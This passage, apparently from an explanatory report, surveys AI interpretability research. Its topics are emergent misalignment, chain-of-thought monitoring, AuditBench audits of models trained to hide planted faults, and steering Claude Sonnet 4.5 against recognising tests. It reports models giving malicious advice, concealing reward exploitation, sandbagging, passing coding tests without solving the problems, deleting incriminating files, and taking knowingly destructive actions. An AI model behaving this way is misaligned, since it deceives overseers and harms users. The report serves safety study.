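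By this test, a short rule reliably described about 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and about 10% in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training clearly helped, but most of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model still had no reliable description, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation. The results were more encouraging for the weights with the largest effects. About a quarter of these had a reliable description, and many of the remaining weights hardly affect the model.

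Outsiders can do this work because OpenAI released its sparse models and code for viewing their circuits. Neuronpedia's *CircuitGPT-Python* (2026) lets people browse one of the models without running it themselves.

### How bad car advice changed GPT-4o

OpenAI has learned more about a commercial model from sparse autoencoders, the tool it had applied to GPT-4 in 2024. Its best-known study is about emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave more generally. Betley and colleagues had discovered this when they trained GPT-4o on code with security holes and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

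*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 examples for each subject. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training and in a reasoning model that the researchers rewarded for wrong answers.

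To find out why, they compared GPT-4o's activations before and after the bad training:

1. They used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features and recorded how active each one was while the models answered 44 questions designed to bring out misbehaviour.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and selected the 10 that caused the most misaligned answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
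4. They read the texts that activated those 10 most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a villain in a story. It also responded to jailbreaks in which a user asks a model to play a character. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

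Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it misaligned. Steering the misaligned models away from it reduced their misbehaviour, almost completely in the model trained on insecure code but less so in the one trained on bad legal advice. These results support the idea that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including some who would give dangerous advice about brakes. New training that rewards bad answers would strengthen such characters because that makes those answers more likely, but it would also strengthen the characters' other habits.

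OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that the misalignment was easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, over 30 steps, reduced its misalignment score to 0%. Training it instead on good health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5% in 35 steps. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues also warn that other forms of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

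A developer who had noticed the bad answers could have tried retraining the model without finding the toxic persona. The autoencoder added an explanation, and possibly an early warning. The toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training examples (300 out of 6,000) were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. In the mixtures the researchers tried, the score rose only once a quarter of the health advice, or three-quarters of the code, was bad.

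However, Wang and colleagues knew which feature to watch because they had already studied obviously misaligned models. When they ranked features without using the misalignment questions, the toxic persona was still among the top 100, but somebody would have had to recognise its importance. They acknowledge that the investigation was relatively easy because they knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it readily, and were comparing models separated by only a brief period of training.

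Even so, OpenAI's researchers found that autoencoders led them to an explanation faster than simpler methods did. They were looking for an unknown cause, which is the use Nanda recommends autoencoders for, so their result is consistent with Google DeepMind's discouraging comparison of autoencoders with plain probes.

Follow-up work has made the explanation more convincing. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Tom Dupré la Tour looked for features that had become less active. The feature whose activity had fallen most was associated with clear, practical advice and the start of the assistant's replies. Strengthening it again reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model he tested, with incoherent answers also below 1%. But weakening such features in the original model often did little harm, so they seem to protect against misbehaviour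 rather than cause it.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn then found similar features in four models with public weights (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). By steering single features, they made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and the same method returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misaligned answers. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is independent evidence that the personas come from ordinary text and are not specific to GPT-4o.

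### Reading the model's reasoning instead

Wang and colleagues found some of the same evidence by reading the model's chain of thought, without examining any activations. In its chain of thought, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini normally referred to its role as ChatGPT. After they rewarded it for writing insecure code, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" instead, a visible sign that something had gone wrong.

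Reading a model's reasoning takes far fewer resources than reverse-engineering the model. A reasoning model writes the text anyway, and a developer can have another model read it and flag anything suspicious. Developers don't have to train an autoencoder or use a model that needs at least 100 times as much compute to run. The reasoning is also in words, so researchers don't have to guess what a feature means, although they still have to ask whether the stated reason is the real one.

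The method works only if models keep reasoning in text that people can follow, and training can undermine this. If an automated grader penalised reasoning that mentions cheating, a model could learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. Amodei saw the same danger in training models on what interpretability tools show.

OpenAI therefore aims to hide the chain of thought from graders during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) disclosed that some graders had seen the reasoning by mistake. The company found little cause for concern in these incidents but still expects that enough grading of the reasoning would make it less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the evidence and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

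Reasoning can become harder to monitor even when it is hidden from graders. Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that monitorability still fell substantially with GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own tests. The design of future models could reduce it further. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers more than once and so can do more computation before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about this feature's effect on Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend it until people could not read the reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

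Such a standard would need agreed measurements. OpenAI has released much of its test suite and added results for several older models to their system cards, so other developers can measure whether reasoning is becoming less informative. If it does, developers will need another way to understand their models. The sparse models are far too small to provide one, and the persona features have so far worked best on misbehaviour that researchers had already seen.

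OpenAI's mechanistic interpretability team would presumably have to develop the alternative. A November 2025 article in MIT Technology Review, quoted by the blogger mishka_discord (2025), identified Dan Mossing as the team's leader. He co-wrote the sparse-model paper, which has six authors, and the persona study, which has eleven in the version that Wang and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. These papers show that OpenAI's interpretability research was still reaching major conferences that year, but the team's size can't be inferred from their author counts, and they don't show how much computing power OpenAI gives it.

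## The case against heavy investment, and whether large models can be understood

All three companies are betting that people can understand at least part of what happens inside a large model, but some critics think they should invest less in interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made the broadest case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The website AI Frontiers published it two months after Google DeepMind's team made autoencoders a lower priority. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) disputed almost every item on Neel Nanda's list of ways the research might make AI safer. These critics take the dangers of AI seriously but think mechanistic interpretability is a poor way to reduce them.

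### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare a large model to the weather. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracing every molecule in the atmosphere, and they doubt that anyone can explain a model by starting from its neurons. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, but a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind, which is less than a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

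Two pioneers of neural networks have expressed similar doubts. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in a picture, the problem would have been solved long ago. According to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo*, Yoshua Bengio said in October 2024 that, for "fundamental reasons", he didn't expect people ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks. He hoped developers could instead break down how an AI reaches its answers into parts that people can interpret.

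This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but a long explanation can still be readable. Nobody knows a country's whole tax code by heart, yet an accountant can look up the rule for one deduction. A short explanation of one behaviour also doesn't imply that the model could be smaller. OpenAI's researchers explained in one sentence why their small model closes brackets wrongly in long lists, and nobody could rebuild the model from that sentence. Hinton's remark rules out a simple rule for recognising pedestrians, but not a complicated rule made of simple steps.

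Some critics go further and argue that understanding is impossible in principle, because a network could hide a deceptive plan as thoroughly as a good cipher hides a message. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that such networks could exist, but replies that training produces only learnable networks, which are unlikely to be the worst cases a mathematician could construct. That seems right. The essay also claims that methods for avoiding such hidden deception almost definitely exist, but nobody has demonstrated one for a large model.

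Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that researchers only assume that a model reasons in steps a person could follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a version of this assumption in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their "Explanatory View Hypothesis" is that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. The opposite view is also an assumption, and comparisons with the weather can't show which is right, so the dispute has to be judged by how much researchers have managed to explain.

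### Edge cases and false assurance

The more worrying part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is that a short explanation leaves out the unusual cases, where risks often arise. They think much of a model's complexity is there to handle these cases, for which no simple rule gives the right answer.

Suppose a model takes a million actions a day, and researchers have an explanation that correctly predicts 99.9% of them. The explanation is still wrong about 1,000 actions a day. If ten of the million actions are dangerous, all ten could be among those 1,000. A developer who knew only the 99.9% figure would feel much safer than the evidence justified.

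Explanations have misled researchers before. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision, often look convincing. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2020 paper in which researchers replaced layers of a model with random values and found that the maps barely changed, so the maps could not have been showing what the model had learned. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron and saw a clear pattern. When they used a different collection of text, the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentence.

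In both cases, though, researchers discovered the mistake with a simple test, and they can run the same kinds of test on newer methods. Ordinary testing can also give false assurance. The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, never chose blackmail but seemed to recognise that the scenario was fake. Partial understanding of a model does harm mainly when a developer treats finding nothing as proof that nothing is there. That is a real danger at a company with a release date to meet, but the remedy is to keep looking and publish how often the method misses things.

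### The record since 2015

Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns on more than a decade of research as "roughly nonexistent". Besides saliency maps and the BERT neuron, they mention feature visualisations, pictures meant to show what a neuron detects. Many of these were abstract and strange unless researchers selected the best ones. They also cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, in which months of intensive work identified a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. The researchers' explanation of how the components worked held up less well when they slightly changed the task's format.

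Segerie says that after he gave a talk on interpretability, someone asked what the point of it was. He had also never seen anyone in industry use Grad-CAM, a popular way of making saliency maps. He concedes that these impressions are not real arguments. His more substantial complaint is that researchers mostly use interpretability to explain behaviour after the fact and rarely to predict anything.

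The bracket circuit is a counterexample, because OpenAI's researchers used it to predict mistakes, though only in small models. The descriptions that led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training examples are a better counterexample, because they were of a commercial model. So "roughly nonexistent" is now too harsh, and it leaves out what researchers learned from the failures.

But much of the recent success fits the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott favour, representation engineering, which looks for meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing how the neurons produce them. Google's probes for cyberattacks and Anthropic's "desperate" vector work similarly. Hendrycks helped to develop representation engineering, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, but the record since 2025 supports his preference for such methods more than his low opinion of the whole field.

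One of the arguments for that preference is weak. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, and infer that individual parts reveal little. But self-repair, in which the remaining layers compensate for the missing ones, could also explain the similar behavior, so the removed layers may have been important.

### Other uses for the same researchers

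Even useful research can be a poor use of talented people. Segerie thinks that conceptual advances in AI safety are more urgent, and that researchers should pursue each safety goal directly instead of hoping one project will serve many. A commenter on his essay objected that he had listed alternatives without showing that they were valuable. This is a serious gap, because to argue that researchers could do more good elsewhere, he needs to estimate how much good the alternatives would do.

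Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, strongly disagreed with Segerie, arguing that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. This is a good reason not to judge new science by a list of expected uses, but it applies equally to other speculative research, so it doesn't show that companies should fund interpretability in particular.

A milder objection is that engineers should keep improving models and leave the theory for later. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford calls this a "wait and see" position. He allows that it may be reasonable, but says that if he held it, he would hope somebody else was doing the research. A company that waits is relying on others to produce results, and there will be none if every company waits.

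Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend spending less on mechanistic interpretability and planning as if it won't work. The second recommendation is sound even if the first is wrong. A company shouldn't release a model on the expectation that a reliable way to inspect models' internals will arrive next year. But it could still fund the research if there were, say, a one-in-ten chance of finding one and no other method was likely to do the same job.

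The case for spending less is also weaker for the companies than for the field as a whole. If a university researcher leaves interpretability for conceptual work, others can do most of the work they leave behind. But Anthropic's researchers can examine Claude's activations, which almost nobody outside the company can do.

### How much remains unexplained

By the companies' own measurements, their dictionaries missed up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, and enough of GPT-4's to make it perform much worse. According to Hyperdimensional, Chris Olah has suggested that a large part of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

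A lower percentage would be better, but it wouldn't tell a developer how much danger remained. A feature's contribution to the average squared size of the activations is roughly

share of tokens on which it is active × strength².

Suppose the average squared size of a model's activations is 100, and one feature is active on one token in a million, at strength 10. The feature contributes 10² ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0001 to that average, which is a millionth of the total. A dictionary could account for 99.99% of the activations and still omit this feature, even if it were part of a plan to sabotage code on rare occasions.

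However, some, but not all, of the unexplained 35% may be harmless noise. The features researchers have found can also be vaguer than their labels. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a feature that seemed to mean "God" but might activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. According to the same post, different teams that mapped the same model produced different maps.

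Circuit tracing has large gaps too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and decided what counted as satisfying, so an outsider testing harder prompts might well get a lower figure. Even the successful graphs covered only part of what the model did. But this was the first version of the method, and later versions could do better.

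Researchers can avoid a dictionary's reconstruction error by tracing the model's own neurons. Most had given up on that because neurons seemed to mix unrelated meanings. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. However, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports mixed evidence from probes that could read only a few neurons at a time. In early layers, features were spread over combinations of neurons, as superposition predicts, but the middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to single features.

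In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in a model's MLP layers give as sparse a description as an autoencoder's features do. They used this to automate the tracing of circuits directly through neurons. But a sparse circuit helps people understand a behaviour only if they can work out what its parts do.

### The neuron for cats and cars

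Nick Cammarata thinks large models can usually be understood. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on October 15, 2026, he argues that most neurons have one central meaning and that researchers, himself included, had failed to recognise it. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup valued at $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The company stands to gain if models are easy to interpret, but Cammarata is arguing against a theory he helped to establish.

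His best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition network. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues used it in *Zoom In* (2020) as a standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings, because it responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's page for beginners, *What are polysemantic neurons*, said that, as far as anyone could tell, the neuron wasn't responding to something cats and cars had in common.

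When Cammarata looked again at the familiar images for one thing they might all show, he saw a V shape. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. It doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, Hindustan Times reports.

The V shape may not fully explain what the neuron detects. AISafety.info's description of the neuron also includes cats' legs, which fit the shape less obviously. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. Researchers could test how much the shape matters by showing the network plain V shapes, along with cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the V. If the neuron responded only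 to the V, the old interpretation would be wrong. If it responded only to Vs on cats or cars, both interpretations would be partly right.

Cammarata attributes most such mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gains related meanings during training. In one example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would find no connection. Superposition, by contrast, would combine unrelated concepts in one neuron.

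The best example quoted in *I Can See Everything*, a long analysis by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, is a neuron in a leading language model. It responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words. This is more convincing than the V shape because the decoded addresses could have contained something else.

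A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had imagined a similar mistake. A neuron's activity rises when something gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, both of which increase entropy. An observer who has never heard of entropy concludes that the neuron has two unrelated meanings.

But a clever observer may also find a connection that the network doesn't use. To explain Cammarata's idea, Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, made up a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, among other things, all of which are made in Italy. Someone who expects a common theme could find one in almost any list. The test can guard against this by including fake neurons, each made by combining the responses of two real neurons chosen at random. If people or AI tools also found "one main job" for most of the fakes, their success with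 the real neurons would be little evidence that those neurons each have one.

### What the 90% counts

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a technical paper that has not yet appeared.

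A pole is presumably one direction of a neuron's output, positive or negative, so 90% of poles is not the same as 90% of neurons. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main function, both poles would have one in only 81% of neurons. Even those neurons could have two different functions, one for each pole.

*I Can See Everything* warns against comparing the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's team could explain in 2023. The models and the standards are both different. The 1.7% were neurons whose written explanation captured more than half the variation in their activity. A neuron can have one main job and still fail that test, because much of its activity may come from the offshoots or from weak responses to other things.

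His newer result is that about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons in the old GPT-2 model have one main meaning, so the comparison is at least no longer between different models. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, but a stricter definition of "one main meaning" could change the figure a great deal.

That is Nanda's main objection. He found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still seem to him to have more than one meaning. The most excited reactions came from people at OpenAI, including Ball, who now works there. An observer quoted by Mowshowitz noticed that most of the enthusiasm came from OpenAI staff outside the field, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought the essay was fine. Mowshowitz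 considers the work an important advance but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He suggests that studying neurons directly might be most of what researchers need, but describes this idea as highly speculative. Independent researchers have not yet confirmed his figures.

### Neurons, behaviours and whole models

Much of the disagreement is about what people mean by understanding a model. Cammarata's figures concern single neurons. To confirm them, researchers would choose neurons at random, describe each one, and use the description to predict the neuron's activity on new text, including weak activity. They would need to use several very different collections of text to avoid repeating the BERT mistake, and get much better results than with the fake neurons. If descriptions passed this test for about 90% of neurons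 in a large model, Cammarata would be right about neurons, and superposition would be a much smaller obstacle than most of the field believed.

People could know what every neuron does and still not know why a model blackmailed someone. Cammarata himself has come to think of neurons less as nouns than as gates that let some information through and block the rest. On that view, a neuron's effect depends on what reaches it and where its output goes.

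An explanation of a behaviour has to predict when the behaviour will occur and when it will stop, on prompts unlike those the researchers studied. Changing the mechanism in the full model also has to change the behaviour as expected. The bracket circuit passed such a test in a small model, and the explanation of Chinchilla partly failed one. Nobody has measured how often researchers succeed when someone else picks the behaviour. If their explanations passed these tests for most of a hundred behaviours that sceptics had chosen in a commercial model, Hendrycks and Hiscott could no longer say that the research has little practical value. If only a quarter passed, the critics would have a strong case for spending less.

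The hard part of understanding a whole model is showing that nothing important has been missed. Cammarata is hopeful because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He thinks understanding the entire network may even be easier than picking out one vague concept, such as deception. But if 2% to 4% of a million poles remained unexplained, that would leave 20,000 to 40,000 where something could be hidden.

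Blind tests with planted faults would give the clearest answer, but they would have to be large. If researchers found all of 300 planted faults, they could be about 95% confident that they would miss no more than 1% of faults of the same kind. No such test could prove the sceptics permanently right, because someone might later build a better tool. But their case would be much stronger if larger dictionaries stopped reducing the unexplained error, or if most of Cammarata's 90% disappeared once researchers included the fake neurons.

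## Whether looking inside finds problems that outside testing misses

Researchers have already run blind tests with planted faults, though on a smaller scale. These tests can help a developer decide whether to spend time studying a model's activations or to do more of what it can already do, such as giving the model tasks, searching its training data and reading its chain of thought. Internal methods are worth using to look for faults only if they find some that the other methods would miss with the same effort.

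In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit its reward system and conceal that it was doing so, then asked four teams who didn't know this to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. So people can find a concealed aim without knowing in advance what it is.

Three of the four teams succeeded, but that doesn't show how much access to the internals helped. Teams differ in skill and luck as well as in tools, and with only four of them, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. A team with both the activations and the training data might also succeed through the data alone, as AI agents often did in the experiment with Claude Haiku 3.5. Running the game again with the same people wouldn't settle this, because they now know the answer.

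In another game that year, Taylor and colleagues asked auditors to pick out models that deliberately underperformed, and prompting alone was not enough. This is evidence that outside testing has limits, but it doesn't show that reading activations would have worked.

### Fifty-six models with planted faults

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit as often as necessary with no memory of earlier attempts. They started from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. Some were obvious, such as constant flattery. Others appeared only in certain situations, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising everything an Anthropic researcher showed the model.

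They planted each behaviour in two ways. Some copies learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using either a milder method or a stricter one that also penalised confessions directly. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training.

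The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. For each tool, the researchers ran 16 audits per model, or 896 in total.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
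| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools don't use activations. In text completion, the model continues a passage without the chat format, so it may reveal things it has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. A second language model, the helper, writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results.

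The internal tools included a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, they made hardly any difference. With the stricter secrecy training, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with them than with chat alone.

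A tool can do harm by distracting the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these. In other cases the evidence was good but the agent couldn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and never found the cheating.

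The autoencoder did help with a model that criticised laws regulating AI. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 audits with ordinary chat and in eight with the autoencoder, because features about regulation prompted it to ask about the subject. But with two of the prompting tools, it found the behaviour 15 times. No internal tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had that model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version.

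These results count against the internal tools as they were in early 2026, and they are more credible because several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has invested heavily in such tools. But the comparison wasn't quite equal. The prompting tools did no better than chat without a helper, so the helper seems to have made the difference. It could write new prompts to follow up a suspicion, while the autoencoder and the oracles always read activations from the same 50 general prompts. A fairer comparison would give them a helper too. One difference favored the internal tools: the agent's budget didn't include the cost of training the autoencoder, which the startup Goodfire had already released.

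The way the researchers planted the faults also favoured text completion. That method succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned their faults from documents, probably because such models can write similar documents. A fault caused by badly chosen rewards would leave no documents to reproduce. On the hardest models, which had learned their faults from conversations and had the stricter secrecy training, audits succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

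AuditBench also includes only models with a planted fault, so it measures how often a method detects faults but not how often it raises false alarms. As in the earlier example of a misalignment check, a developer needs both rates to judge how likely a flagged model is to have a fault.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising a test

The most informative use of a model's internals before a release involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed to have nothing wrong with it. Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that tempted it to act badly, for example by deleting evidence against itself. It misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

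Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that had tested the model, also couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to evaluation awareness. A developer could discard answers that mention a test, but the model might also recognise a test without saying so. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether this unstated recognition affected the model's behaviour, and how the model would behave without it.

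The researchers first compared the finished model with a version from earlier in its training, using a sparse autoencoder to look for features that had become more active on tests of misalignment. Features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were among those whose activity had risen most. On the honeypots, they read activations only from the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests couldn't have activated the features.

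Another comparison used only the scores that two models give each possible next token:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Suppose the word "test" scores 3 in Sonnet 4.5 and 1 in its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4 (the numbers are invented). With α at 1, the difference of 2 is added to Sonnet 4.5's score, making it 5. The amplified model wrote more often, and earlier, about being tested, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 itself hadn't mentioned it. So researchers could find some signs of the growing awareness of being tested without interpreting any activations.

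To find out whether the awareness mattered, the researchers steered the model against it. They tried 14 directions. Ten were features from the autoencoder, and the other four came from pairs of short prompts. For one pair, they gave the model "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario.", recorded its activations at the last token of each, and subtracted:

d = a(fictional) − a(real)

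x′ = x − c × d

Here d is the direction, x is the model's activations at any token during the test, and c sets the strength. If the two sentences gave activations of (3, 1) and (1, 1), d would be (2, 0). Anything the sentences have in common cancels out, as the second number does here. With c at 0.5, activations of (4, 5) would become (3, 5), and the model would process the scenario as slightly less fictional. If c is too low it has no effect, and if it is too high the model produces gibberish, so the researchers adjusted it by hand and used a classifier to exclude garbled answers.

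All 14 directions made the model write less often that it suspected a test. Some also made it misbehave:

| Test | Suspected a test in writing, before steering | Misbehaved before steering | Misbehaved after steering, worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8% to 9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Any strong disturbance might damage a model's judgement, so the researchers also steered with ten features chosen at random, at the same strength as the features related to testing. The random features reduced the model's suspicion by less and never caused misbehaviour. This is a good control for the features related to testing, but a weaker one for the four directions made from pairs of prompts, because the researchers didn't match the random features' strength to theirs.

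The 8% to 9% is also the worst result from 14 attempts. Most directions gave between 0% and 5%, so the highest figure is probably partly due to chance. Even if there had been only one attempt, eight failures in 100 would be consistent with a true rate between about 4% and 15%.

Anthropic couldn't rule out that some directions represented ethics as well as evaluation awareness, though the prompts used to make them don't mention good or bad behaviour. Steering may also have affected the model's reasoning. In one scenario the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the incriminating files without writing anything about the decision, which is unusual when a model misbehaves without steering.

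The researchers also collected 1,000 answers without steering from the earlier version of the model, which misbehaved occasionally. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of these features predicted which ones would be misaligned. The effect was in the expected direction but only slightly better than chance, so most of the variation must have other causes.

This simple method was enough because the researchers only wanted to know whether the model's good behaviour depended on recognising a test. They could find out by changing its activations and observing what it did, without having to trust a label or trace the mechanism, which Anthropic says it doesn't yet understand. This fits Nanda's view that simple methods work best once researchers have chosen the concept. The autoencoder was useful earlier, when they were looking for what had changed during training.

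The rise from 0% is less alarming when compared with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and more than 40% of the sabotage tests. Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than that, even when steered in the worst direction. In longer simulated conversations, steering mostly made the model go along with harmful instructions. In one, it trained a program on users' data marked "do not use", and wrote that this broke the rules. Anthropic found no sign that the model intended to fool its examiners, and suspects that recognising a test reminds it of its principles.

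Nobody knows what Sonnet 4.5 would have done outside a test, so nobody can check how accurate the steered figures are. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a related project in which researchers avoid this problem by training models to act differently during evaluations. They then know how the models act outside evaluations and can check whether steering recovers that behavior.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and called it very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet. The experiment changed how much confidence to place in the perfect score, but not the decision to release. More realistic scenarios might have exposed the same gap without steering, and Anthropic says it needs them too. Anthropic didn't compare the effort each approach would take.

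### Internal evidence in later system cards

The next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also wrote that it recognised that it was being tested. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to publish full results for its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because it didn't trust them to represent real behaviour. The model's awareness of being tested did affect what Anthropic was willing to conclude, but reading the model's answers was enough to detect that awareness.

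Ordinary tests of Claude Opus 4.5 found a few cases in which the model left out information, including something concerning about Anthropic, and Anthropic investigated these by monitoring features inside the model. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles and attribution graphs. It also repeated the steering test and found a modest rise in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He thought the company was right to release the model but that its process for such decisions was breaking down.

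None of this seems to have changed Anthropic's overall assessment of risk. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on the basis that it didn't differ substantially from Opus 4.6 on any of the main risks. His *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes Anthropic's May assessment, which rated that model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview.

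Anthropic reported a more pointed internal finding in the middle of the year. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted, and its activations indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. Someone watching only the model's behaviour could have seen the recklessness but might have taken it for a mistake. The activations suggested it was not a mistake, so if that reading is right, looking inside added information that behaviour alone might not have revealed. Anthropic (2026) still judged the alignment risk to be very low, and on June 25 it corrected a summary that had mistakenly called the risk low.

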